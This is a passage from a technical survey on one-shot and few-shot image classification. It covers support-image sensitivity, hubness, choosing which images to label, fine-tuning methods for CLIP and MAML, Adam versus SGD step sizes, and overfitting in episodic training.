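Agarwal and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the margins between classes. In one CIFAR-FS test task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidate images per class reached 94.3% accuracy, so linear boundaries can separate those five classes well. With the worst single image of each class, accuracy on the same task was 2.90%.

Even when a straight line can separate two classes perfectly, a classifier given one image per class finds a good border reliably only if the gap between the classes is large compared with their spread. Suppose the images of one class lie along a horizontal strip at height 1, from −10 to 10, and the images of the other lie along a parallel strip at height −1. A horizontal line between the strips separates them perfectly. But if the upper support image lies at −8 and the lower one at 8, the line equidistant from those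 two points is almost vertical. It cuts both strips almost in half and classifies only 51% of the images correctly.

To say how large, Agarwal and colleagues prove a theorem for two classes with normally distributed embeddings in $d$ dimensions. The class centres are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and every coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$. The theorem requires, for some $t>0$,

$$\lVert\mu\rVert=\big(d+\sqrt{2dt}+2t\big)\,\sigma$$

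If the classes are far enough apart, there is a chance of $(1-e^{-t})^2$ or better that one random image of each class gives a border whose error rate does not exceed $\Phi\big(-(d+\sqrt{2dt}+2t)\big)$. The required separation grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a classifier will be sensitive to its support images unless its classes are very well separated.

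The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so classes that fail to meet it may still be easy to learn from one image each. It is also much stricter than the proof needs. The proof uses a ball of radius $r\sigma$ around each class centre. Two points in the same ball are at most $2r\sigma$ apart, and two points in different balls are at least $2\lVert\mu\rVert-2r\sigma$ apart. If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ exceeds $2r\sigma$, every point in a ball is therefore closer to any support image in that ball than to any in the other, so the border crosses neither ball.

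The remaining step is to make $r$ large enough for a random image to fall inside the ball. An image's squared distance from its class centre averages $d\sigma^2$, so the distance itself is about $\sqrt d\,\sigma$. The proof seems to use $r$ where it needs $r^2$. With that corrected, a standard bound gives

$$r=\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{dt}+2t}$$

and the required separation grows only as the square root of the dimension. (The printed error rate cannot be right either. It equals $\Phi(-\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma)$, the error rate of the best possible border, which two random images will almost never produce. The argument supports $\Phi(-r)$.)

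High average accuracy requires even less distance between the centres. If $D$ is this distance and $\sigma=1$, the calculation for the earlier two-class example gives a one-shot accuracy of about $\Phi\big(D^2/\sqrt{8D^2+12d}\big)$. In high dimensions, $D$ then has to grow only as the fourth root of $d$ to maintain the same accuracy. The following distances are for MetaOptNet's embeddings, which have 2,560 dimensions, with $t=3$ so that the guarantees cover 90% of support pairs.

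| Requirement | Distance between centres | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as printed | 5,380 | $d$ |
| Same argument with $r^2$ | 209 | $\sqrt d$ |
| 99% accuracy on average | 21 | $\sqrt[4]{d}$ |

Images in this example typically lie about 51 from their class centre, so the theorem as printed requires the centres to be more than 100 times that distance apart. The last row is an average over random support images, so it does not apply to support images found by searching for the worst ones. The effective dimension of real embeddings is also far lower than their number of coordinates.

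The experiments support the margin argument better than the theorem does. When Agarwal and colleagues trained networks on worst-case support images, the base classes became tighter and further apart. The search then mostly stopped finding harmful images of the base classes, though it still found harmful images of novel classes.

### Hubs

Some images have embeddings close to those of images from many different classes. Researchers call these embeddings hubs because they are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Fei, Gao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Z-Score Normalization, Hubness, and Few-Shot Learning* that hubs harm few-shot classifiers. They counted how often each of the 12,000 test images of miniImageNet was among the five nearest neighbours of another image. Most images had low counts, and a small group had very high ones.

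Part of the reason is simple geometry. Let $m$ be the mean of all embeddings and $z$ a random one. For a given embedding $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-z\rVert^2=\lVert x-m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert z-m\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so an image near the overall mean is closer than average to the other images. Fei and colleagues also blame the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so makes the embeddings of different classes point in similar directions.

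If a support image is a hub, the classifier assigns many query images to the hub's class regardless of what they show. In a one-shot task, the class has no other support image to pull the prototype away from the hub. The difference in length between the two prototype errors had a similar effect in the two-class example. But hubs alone cannot explain the worst support sets. If a hub attracted every query in a 5-way task, the classifier would still label the queries from the hub's own class correctly, so accuracy would be 20%, not 5%.

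Fei and colleagues' remedy is z-score normalisation, which subtracts the average of an embedding's numbers from each of them, then divides by their standard deviation. All embeddings then have the same length, and the mean of the embeddings usually lies closer to the origin. With a ResNet-12 prototypical network on miniImageNet, this raised accuracy from 63.38% to 66.06% at one shot and from 81.22% to 81.73% at five. Across their experiments, the gains were 1.3 to 5.3 points at one shot and 0.2 to 2.5 at five.

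*Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty et al., 2023) proves that hubs disappear if embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere. An even spread would also mix up the classes, so the paper's method, noHub, balances evenness against keeping similar images close together. It is transductive because it rearranges the support and query embeddings together. A variant, noHub-S, also uses the support labels. The table gives average accuracy over six classifiers on miniImageNet with a ResNet-18. Skewness measures how unevenly the nearest-neighbour counts are distributed.

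| Treatment of embeddings | Skewness, 1-shot | Accuracy, 1-shot | Accuracy, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.349 | 55.74 | 69.83 |
| Division by length | 0.937 | 68.22 | 81.58 |
| noHub | 0.315 | 72.58 | 82.58 |
| noHub-S | 0.276 | 73.64 | 82.61 |

Compared with division by length, noHub-S added 5.42 points at one shot and 1.03 at five. Removing hubs may not explain the whole gain, because these treatments also change the embeddings in other ways. ReRep, an older method in the same comparison, raised skewness to 3.655 and still scored 60.76% at one shot, five points better than no treatment.

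A simpler approach removes what all the classes in a task have in common. *Alleviating the Sample Selection Bias in Few-shot Learning* (2022) describes a method that estimates the centre of the whole task and removes the part of each embedding that points in that direction. In tests by Trosten and colleagues, this method scored 1.75 points higher than dividing each embedding by its length at one shot, and 0.52 points higher at five.

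Newer backbones still have hubs. *GICDM* (2026) reports them in the embeddings of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, with DINOv2 the least affected of four image networks. That paper is about judging generated images, so it does not show how many one-shot mistakes the hubs cause. Some hubs are useful, because an image close to many others of its own class makes a good prototype. *Query-aware Hub Prototype Learning for Few-Shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a method that labels 3D scans using prototypes built from such hubs.

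### Choosing which image to label

If unlabelled photographs are plentiful and only the labels are scarce, one can choose which image to label, such as the most central one in each class, instead of drawing it at random. Suppose embeddings vary equally in 35 directions, the effective dimension that Sorscher and colleagues found for ResNet-50. The most central of 400 images then has about 43% of the squared error of a random one, compared with 50% for the average of two random images. Labelling the most central image is therefore slightly better than labelling two random ones. Agarwal and colleagues' search did much better because it used the query labels to find images whose combined errors happened to reduce accuracy very little.

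The choice of image also matters in segmentation, the task of outlining objects in a picture. *Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation with Transductive Fine-tuning* (2022) tested every test image of each class as the only support image. The overlap between predicted and true outlines averaged 56.3%, but it was 61.2% with the image at the centre of the class's embeddings.

In that experiment, the class of each image was already known. Without labels, one has to cluster the images and hope that the clusters match the classes. *Instance Selection Mechanisms for Human-in-the-Loop Systems in Few-Shot Learning* (2022) compares ways of choosing images for a person to label in 5-way 1-shot tasks. Choosing by cluster beat random choice for the first few labels, while choosing the images with the least certain predictions did worse. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based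 on Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same kind of clustering with embeddings from large pre-trained models.

With several images per class, the most central ones are no longer the obvious choice, because they may all be alike. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) describes a program that learns to choose whole support sets for outlining anatomical structures. The program beat the other selection methods at every support size, and its sets covered a wider range of appearances. One set included a distorted image. The benefit of choosing well shrinks as the set grows. *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) reports a clearer difference from ordinary selection with five examples per class than with ten. Selection is impossible if only one photograph of a class exists, as can happen with a rare species.

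## What goes wrong when the network is fine-tuned on one image per class?

An unrepresentative support image can misplace the boundary between classes even when the backbone is frozen. Fine-tuning on that image also changes the network's weights, anywhere from only the last layer to every layer, and the extra damage depends on which layers change and by how much.

### Training only the last layer

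With one image in each of two classes, fitting a last layer mostly leads back to the nearest-prototype rule. Take the maximum-margin classifier, which looks for the flat border with the widest empty strip around it. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the support embeddings, it needs the shortest vector $w$, with an offset $b$, that satisfies

$$w\cdot z_1+b\ge 1,\qquad w\cdot z_2+b\le -1$$

The strip is $2/\lVert w\rVert$ wide. Subtracting one condition from the other gives $w\cdot(z_1-z_2)\ge 2$, so $w$ cannot be shorter than $2/\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert$, and it is that short only if it points along $z_1-z_2$. The border is then

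$$(z_1-z_2)\cdot\Big(x-\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}\Big)=0$$

which is the set of points equally far from $z_1$ and $z_2$. Nearest-prototype classification draws exactly the same border.

Logistic regression starts out the same way. Suppose the $N$ support embeddings have length 1 and all the weights start at zero, so that every class begins with probability $1/N$. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the average loss gives class $k$ the weights

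$$w_k=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,(z_k-\bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the support embeddings. Since $\bar z\cdot x$ is the same for every class, the classifier picks the class with the largest $z_k\cdot x$, which is the class with the nearest support embedding. With two classes, further steps only make it more confident. With five, they can tilt the borders somewhat if some support images resemble each other more than others.

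The 2,560 weights of a last layer do less harm than you might expect from their number, because each gradient step only adds multiples of the five support embeddings to the weights of each class. If the weights start at zero, training can vary only 25 multiples. A random start is riskier because training leaves the weights at their random values in the other 507 of the 512 directions. These values add noise unrelated to the photographs to the scores of every query image, unless the starting weights are small or training adds larger ones.

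### How little MAML changes the backbone

Fine-tuning the backbone can change which photographs it places close together, which training a new last layer can't do. A ResNet-12 has 12.4 million weights, and the five support images give little guidance on how to change them. A nearest-prototype classifier already labels all five correctly, so more training can only make it more confident, for example by moving their embeddings further apart. If only the lion stands in snow, a stronger response to snow separates the embeddings as well as a stronger response to manes. The same altered weights are used to embed query images, so a lion on grass may end up further from the lion prototype.

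MAML makes such changes by design, since its inner steps adjust every layer to fit the five support images. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested how much these adjustments matter. They trained MAML on miniImageNet in the usual way, with four convolutional layers and a last layer, then froze some of the layers while the network adapted to novel classes.

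| Layers frozen during adaptation | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Adapting the whole backbone raised accuracy by 0.6 points with one image per class and by 2.1 points with five. The one-shot gain is barely larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar each layer's output was before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. The last layer has to change because the classes are numbered differently from task to task.

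Raghu and colleagues then removed backbone adaptation from training as well. The resulting method, ANIL (almost no inner loop), adapts only the last layer. On miniImageNet, it scored 46.7% at one shot and 61.5% at five shots, against 46.9% and 63.1% for MAML. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, it scored 96.2% against MAML's 93.7%. They also found that they could discard the last layer after training and classify by cosine similarity to the support images, which makes MAML at one shot a nearest-prototype classifier trained in an unusual way.

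MAML's outer step favours starting weights from which the inner steps are safe, so these results do not show that fine-tuning any backbone on five images is harmless. An ordinary pre-trained backbone has not been trained this way, and *Few and Fewer* reports tests in which fine-tuning usually lowered one-shot accuracy. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues saw a small average gain, but it came from fairly weak networks, which had more room for improvement.

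Changing the backbone can also help if training has prepared the network for it. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the backbone and keeps the last layer fixed, the reverse of ANIL. BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset, where the original features presumably fit less well.

### Class names as a prior

CLIP has a safeguard that a network trained on images alone lacks. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify without any labelled images, one embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a lion" for each class $c$ and compares the resulting vector $t_c$ with the image embedding $x$:

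$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\tau\,x\cdot t_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\tau\,x\cdot t_{c'})}$$

All embeddings have length 1, and $\tau$ is a scale factor. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, this untuned classifier averages 64.1% over 11 datasets with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The other CLIP results below also use this version unless stated otherwise. Tests of CLIP normally use all the classes of a dataset together, from 10 types of land in EuroSAT's satellite photographs to 1,000 classes in ImageNet. A one-shot training set therefore contains between 10 and 1,000 labelled images, and the scores are not comparable with those for 5-way tasks.

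The text embeddings act as a prior, which in statistics means an estimate made before the data arrive. Suppose the text-based prototype of a class lies at squared distance $B^2$ from the class centre, and the within-class variance is $V$. If one mixes it with the average of $K$ support images, giving the images a weight of $\lambda$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-\lambda)^2B^2+\lambda^2\frac{V}{K}$$

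The best weight is $\lambda=K/(K+n_0)$, where $n_0=V/B^2$, and the error is then $V/(K+n_0)$. The class name is worth $n_0$ extra images. If it is as far off as a typical photograph, $n_0$ is 1, and using the name halves the error at one shot but reduces it by only a sixth at five. (This is a rough guide, because CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy somewhat different regions.)

A linear probe on CLIP ignores the class names and trains a new last layer on the image embeddings alone. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists an average one-shot accuracy of 45.83% for the probe, about 18 points below untuned CLIP. On cat and dog breeds, the probe scored 44.06% and untuned CLIP 88.3%. The probe did better only on flowers and on EuroSAT, where it scored 49.23% against 42.2%, presumably because the names of land types are a poor guide to satellite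 photographs. With 16 images per class, the probe averaged 78.79%. Because its training leaves the backbone unchanged, the low one-shot score reflects the loss of the prior knowledge that class names provide more than damage from training.

### How prompt tuning can lose to no tuning

CoOp, a method from 2022, keeps the class names and both encoders but replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors. It adjusts them until the resulting text embeddings classify the support images well. The prior is only a starting point, because the training loss does not keep the text embeddings near their original positions.

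Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters*, list one-shot results for two versions of CoOp, apparently with 4 and 16 learned vectors. The longer prompt did worse than untuned CLIP on four of the 11 datasets:

| Dataset | Untuned CLIP | CoOp, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 65.7 |
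| Aircraft models | 24.7 | 20.8 |
| Food101 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| Caltech101 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

CoOp still averaged 67.6% over all 11 datasets, compared with 65.1% without tuning, so it helps more often than it hurts. The shorter prompt lost accuracy only on Food101, where neither version caught up with untuned CLIP even with 16 images per class.

CoOp's prompts also fit the classes they were tuned on at the expense of others. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues that was not limited to one image per class, CoOp learned its prompt from half the classes in each dataset. Its accuracy averaged 82.69% on those classes but 63.22% on the other half, 11 points lower than without tuning.

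Some of the published failures may come from the training set-up. For CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp that adapts the learned vectors to each image, Yang and colleagues list 12.68% accuracy on the aircraft dataset with one labelled example per class, about half that of untuned CLIP. Mohammad and colleagues list 28.1% for the same method and dataset, which is better than untuned CLIP.

### Keeping CLIP close to where it started

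ManiPT, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, puts the prior into the training loss. It learns 16 prompt vectors in every layer of both encoders, about 246,000 numbers in all, and leaves the rest of CLIP alone. Two devices limit what these vectors can do. One is a penalty that grows as the embeddings turn away from their original directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+12\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}})$$

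The penalties $\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}$ each average 1 minus the cosine similarity between new and reference embeddings. The reference for an image is its original embedding, and the reference for text is the average embedding of several descriptions of the class written by a language model. For vectors of length 1, 1 minus the cosine similarity is half the squared distance, so each penalty works like a Gaussian prior centred on the reference.

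The other device adds each tuned embedding $h$ to the original embedding $z$ and scales the result back to length 1:

$$f=\frac{z+h}{\lVert z+h\rVert}$$

The sum of two vectors of equal length lies midway between them, so this halves the angle by which tuning can turn an embedding.

| Method | 1-shot average | 16-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 45.83 | 78.79 |
| CoOp | 67.56 | 79.89 |
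| MaPLe | 69.27 | 81.79 |
| PromptSRC | 72.32 | 82.87 |
| ManiPT | 74.75 | 84.64 |

MaPLe and PromptSRC also learn prompts for both encoders, and PromptSRC adds its own penalties. ManiPT leads CoOp by 7.19 points with one image per class and by 4.75 with 16, which would be expected if restraining the model matters most when images are few.

Yang and colleagues tested ManiPT's parts by training on half the classes, not with one image per class. Leaving the original text embedding out of the sum lowered the score by 2.37 points on the training classes and 1.42 on the others, while leaving out the original image embedding lowered it by 0.42 on each. The text prior seems to matter more than the image prior. The language model's descriptions mattered less than the text embedding, since replacing them with "a photo of a" and the class name lowered the score by 0.17 points on the training classes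 and 1.09 on the others.

Their theoretical guarantee adds little when each class has only one image. For 47 texture classes, 95% confidence and CLIP's usual scale of $\tau=100$, one term of the upper bound on the expected loss is already 176, whereas assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 3.9.

Mohammad and colleagues, writing in March 2026, keep the prior in the final score instead. Their method, TOGA, builds on Tip-Adapter, which stores the support embeddings and adds their evidence to the text scores:

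$$\text{score}_c(x)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,e^{-\beta(1-s_c)}$$

In this one-shot form, $s_c$ is the similarity between the stored image of class $c$ and the query after a small learned adjustment. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the image evidence, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that evidence fades as similarity falls. A single photograph can shift the score for "lion" but cannot replace what CLIP learned about lions in pretraining.

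TOGA trains the adjustment with the help of a larger network. It cuts each support image into 18 overlapping views, ranging from the whole image to ninths of it, and links the views and the class names in a graph. The larger network passes information along the links, keeps the most useful half of the views and produces its own class scores, which enter the training loss. Mohammad and colleagues discard this network after training, so classification takes no more computation than with Tip-Adapter.

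TOGA averaged 72.2% at one shot. This is 5.9 points above the best rival in the paper's main table, but the rivals there seem to use a weaker version of CLIP than TOGA does, with an untuned ImageNet accuracy of 60.3% instead of 66.7%. In a supplementary table that uses the same backbone for both methods, TOGA leads Tip-Adapter by an average of 5.8 points at one shot and 2.3 at eight, across ten datasets that exclude ImageNet. Even this may overstate TOGA's lead at one shot, because Tip-Adapter scores 69.7% on flowers in that table but 80.0% with the weaker backbone, which suggests its settings were poor. TOGA leads PLOT++, the best prompt-tuning method in the supplement, by 1.5 points.

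Mohammad and colleagues also chose TOGA's settings separately for each dataset, using a labelled validation set that a true one-shot task would lack.

### Is the Adam optimiser to blame?

The usual argument for training only a few prompts or a small adapter is that a whole network has too many weights to fit to so few images. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* disputes this. It reports tests that fine-tuned all the transformer blocks in both of CLIP's encoders, about 123 million weights, for 30 passes through the support set. The tests compared two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient $g_j$, while Adam divides by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size:

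$$\text{SGD: }\ \Delta\theta_j=-\eta\,g_j\qquad\qquad \text{Adam: }\ \Delta\theta_j=-\eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $m_j$ is a running average of the gradient, $v_j$ a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant. Both optimisers used a learning rate of $\eta=0.0001$. The table gives one-shot accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets and three random seeds.

| Version of CLIP | Untuned | Adam | SGD |
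|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.2 | 8.8 | 67.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1 | 10.3 | 72.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 71.3 | 18.1 | 78.3 |

Fine-tuned with Adam, the ViT-B/16 model scored 3.3% on 37 pet breeds and 1.1% on 100 aircraft models, which is close to random guessing. Fine-tuning the same weights on the same images with SGD raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average. The largest gain was on EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 42.2% to 73.8% with ten labelled images.

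SGD with momentum, which uses the running average $m_j$ but not the division, did almost as well as plain SGD, so the division must cause the collapse. According to the paper, a small support set makes $v_j$ too small, so Adam divides by too small a number and takes steps that are too long.

The steps were certainly too long, but the small support set is probably not the main reason. On the first step, $m_j$ equals $g_j$ and $\sqrt{v_j}$ equals its absolute value, so Adam moves nearly every weight by $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. For $d$ weights, the length of that step is about

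$$\eta\sqrt d=0.0001\times\sqrt{122{,}683{,}392}\approx 1.1$$

This formula does not include the number of images. Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as long as SGD's on the three datasets examined. In the paper's measurements, Adam's scaled gradient was only about three times as long with the few-shot statistics as with statistics from the full training data. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from using the same learning rate for two optimisers that need different ones.

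With a small support set, Adam can also keep taking nearly full-sized steps after the network has fit its few images and has little left to learn. The gradients shrink at that point, which slows SGD. Adam's step size, however, depends on the ratio $m_j/\sqrt{v_j}$, where $m_j$ and $v_j$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. If the gradients shrink tenfold, $m_j$ eventually shrinks tenfold and $v_j$ a hundredfold, so the ratio stays the same.

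A further test supports the step-size explanation. When Adam's learning rate was multiplied by a constant to make its first step as long as SGD's, its average accuracy across six datasets and all five numbers of shots rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. Lower learning rates or a gradual start also restored Adam's accuracy. SGD was less sensitive to the learning rate, which is an advantage when there are no spare images for choosing one, but one-shot fine-tuning can also work with Adam. ManiPT and TOGA both used versions of Adam.

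### The number of weights or the distance they move?

The one-shot accuracy of ViT-B/16 on the 11 datasets shows no tendency to fall as more of its weights become trainable, which suggests that the number of trained weights does not determine how badly a model overfits.

| Method | Numbers trained | 1-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp, two versions | About 2,000 and 8,000 | 67.2 and 67.6 |
| ManiPT | About 246,000 | 74.75 |
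| TOGA | 21.7 million | 72.2 |
| All transformer blocks, SGD | About 123 million | 72.8 |
| All transformer blocks, Adam | About 123 million | 10.3 |

The scores come from three papers with different training procedures, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Full fine-tuning scores roughly the same as the best restrained methods. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* claims that full fine-tuning beats representative methods that train few weights, including CoOp, but ManiPT scores higher than full fine-tuning.

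How far training moves the model from its starting point explains these results better than the number of weights trained. The bound that Kim and colleagues use for few-shot learning supports this, since it includes a measure of that distance but not a count of weights. The count still matters indirectly, because at a fixed learning rate the length of Adam's first step grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights trained. Training 8,000 weights instead of 123 million therefore makes that step about 120 times shorter, which may partly explain why researchers saw full fine-tuning fail and small adapters succeed.

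The evidence for full fine-tuning comes from models that start with class names and good features, so it does not contradict the accuracy losses that *Few and Fewer* found on 5-way tasks with five images and no class names. None of these studies tested whether smaller update steps would have prevented those losses.

Even with SGD, fine-tuning CLIP on one image per class moved the weights slightly too far. On a straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, the loss on test images was lowest about 86% of the way along for EuroSAT and the pet photographs. For textures it was lowest at 70%, so the last part of the training fitted the support images at the expense of others.

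The final weights also depend on which images are drawn. The distance between two solutions from different support sets was 1.05 to 1.20 times their average distance from the original model. If both had moved equally far, only about 28% to 45% of the squared movement was common to them, and the rest was specific to the images drawn. On the line between two such solutions, the test loss was lowest somewhere in the middle. Averaging the weights therefore cancels some of the errors, much as averaging embeddings does for a prototype, but it requires a second set of labelled images.

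## How does episodic training overfit to its training classes and tasks?

A network can overfit during episodic training, before it is fine-tuned on novel classes. Episodic training uses one-shot tasks drawn only from base classes, and the network can learn ways of solving them that do not work for other classes.

### Solving tasks without the support images

The crudest shortcut is to link each base class permanently to a number and ignore the support images. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, define the complete form of this failure as

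$$I(\hat y;\,S\mid x,\theta)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the query image $x$ and the weights $\theta$, the support set $S$ provides no further information about the prediction $\hat y$. Such a network can still label new photographs of its base classes correctly, so testing it on those photographs would not expose the problem.

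To provoke memorisation, Yin and colleagues gave each miniImageNet base class a permanent number from 1 to 5, with 12 or 13 classes sharing each number. They built each training episode from one class per number. MAML then scored 26.3% on 5-way 1-shot tasks from novel classes, where guessing would score 20% and a simple nearest-neighbour classifier scored 41.1%. On base classes, MAML labelled query images accurately before it had adapted to any support images.

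Their remedy adds a penalty on the information stored in the weights that stay fixed during adaptation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the learned distribution of weights, $q$, has moved from a fixed reference distribution, $r$. It limits how much the weights can store about the base classes, so the network has to rely on the support images, and accuracy rose to 43.6%. The network can still memorise if the constant $\beta$ is too small, and it cannot do the task if $\beta$ is too large.

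Standard 5-way tasks avoid the problem more simply, by renumbering the classes at random in every episode. A network that ignores the support set then cannot average more than 20% accuracy, and its expected loss cannot fall below $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) reports that, on shuffled episodes, MAML stayed close to chance without its inner adaptation step but learned normally with one step. On an artificial regression task, which has no class numbers to shuffle, MAML without the step reached zero training loss but overfitted to its training tasks.

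Prototypical networks also benefit from reshuffling the class numbers, although they always compare queries with support images. If each class kept the same number throughout training, two classes with the same number would never appear together in an episode, so the network would never have to separate them. It could solve every episode by sorting all 64 base classes into five clusters.

Another shortcut works even when the class numbers are reshuffled. A backbone that maps each base class to a single point, as in the earlier example, solves any base-class episode. This shortcut uses the support set but may not help with novel classes such as lions.

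### The gap between base and novel classes

Agarwal and colleagues tested three methods on 5-way 1-shot tasks drawn from base (training) and novel classes. R2D2 and MetaOptNet-Ridge fit the last layer by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. MetaOptNet-SVM fits it with a support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The table gives each method's average accuracy with randomly chosen support images.

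| Benchmark | Method | Base classes | Novel classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | R2D2 | 87.68 | 68.86 | 18.82 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 99.23 | 71.21 | 28.02 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-SVM | 91.93 | 70.79 | 21.14 |
| FC100 | R2D2 | 84.24 | 37.91 | 46.33 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 92.54 | 39.13 | 53.41 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-SVM | 94.13 | 38.19 | 55.94 |

With one labelled image per class, MetaOptNet-Ridge nearly always classifies images from the CIFAR-FS base classes correctly. It also has the highest accuracy on novel classes, so a large gap between base and novel accuracy does not by itself mean that a method is worse than the others.

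Both benchmarks divide the same 100 classes, but the gap on FC100 is about twice as large. FC100 keeps related classes on the same side of the split, which makes training on the base classes less relevant to the novel ones. This split also makes the test tasks harder, because the 20 novel classes come from only four broad categories and more of them look alike. The table does not show how much each effect contributes to the larger gap.

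The gaps probably also arise partly because the models were tested on some of the photographs they were trained on. Agarwal and colleagues drew their base-class tasks from all 600 images of each class, so those tasks must have included training images. However, Chen and colleagues' Meta-Baseline model had a similar gap, 23.09 points, when it was tested on base-class images it had not been trained on.

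Training on more classes helps up to a point, but that point varies. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning*, one-shot accuracy levelled off above 48 training classes. On tieredImageNet, Chen and colleagues went from 64 training classes to 351, with more images per class, and one-shot accuracy on the same novel classes rose from 58.44% to 69.52%.

### Training on the worst support images

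Agarwal and colleagues tried training on the support images that make a classifier fail badly. They ran their greedy search during training so that each episode used the most harmful support images the search could find. The table shows accuracy with the worst support images after ordinary training and after this worst-case training.

| Benchmark | Method | Base, ordinary | Base, worst-case | Novel, ordinary | Novel, worst-case |
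|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | R2D2 | 13.83 | 46.34 | 6.14 | 6.76 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 77.75 | 90.08 | 5.17 | 5.38 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-SVM | 9.74 | 93.47 | 5.27 | 4.97 |
| FC100 | R2D2 | 8.95 | 45.01 | 6.13 | 6.44 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 14.27 | 79.67 | 5.44 | 5.47 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-SVM | 18.05 | 90.37 | 5.29 | 6.08 |

For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, worst-case accuracy rose from 9.74% to 93.47% on base classes but stayed near 5% on novel classes. Average accuracy rose to 99.08% on base classes but only from 70.79% to 71.11% on novel ones, which widened the gap between them to 28 points. On FC100, the same training lowered average accuracy on novel classes by 2.27 points.

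This is unusually clear evidence of meta-overfitting. Worst-case training pulled the images of each base class into a tight cluster but did little to cluster the images of novel classes. MetaOptNet-Ridge shows a similar gap after ordinary training on CIFAR-FS, with worst-case accuracy of 77.75% on base classes and 5.17% on novel ones.

*Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* compared ways of choosing training episodes and found that sampling evenly across difficulty levels gave better accuracy than concentrating on hard episodes.

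### When more practice lowers accuracy on novel classes

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary pre-trained backbone further on episodes. During this training, accuracy on unseen images of base classes kept rising, while accuracy on novel classes could fall. This happened even with larger datasets, including one with 800 base classes, so they attribute the fall to the classes rather than to a shortage of images.

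A limited amount of episodic training still helped. Chen and colleagues used validation classes to choose which version of the model to keep, and on one-shot tasks that version scored higher than the original backbone by 4.26 points on miniImageNet and 0.55 on tieredImageNet. With five shots, the gain was 1.50 points on miniImageNet and zero on tieredImageNet.

They also trained the same kind of network on miniImageNet episodes alone, without the ordinary classification stage.

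| Training | Base, 1-shot | Novel, 1-shot | Base, 5-shot | Novel, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, then episodes | 86.42 | 63.33 | 93.54 | 80.02 |
| Episodes only | 86.74 | 58.54 | 94.47 | 74.95 |

Of the two networks, the one trained on episodes alone was slightly more accurate on base classes but about five percentage points less accurate on novel ones. Choosing between them by base-class accuracy would therefore select the one that does worse on novel classes.

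The benefit of episodic training also depends on how closely the novel classes resemble the base classes. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the categories of tieredImageNet, so that related classes could appear in both the base and novel sets, the one-shot gain from episodic training grew from 0.76 to 2.81 points. In a version with only 64 base classes, it grew from 1.53 to 4.24 points.

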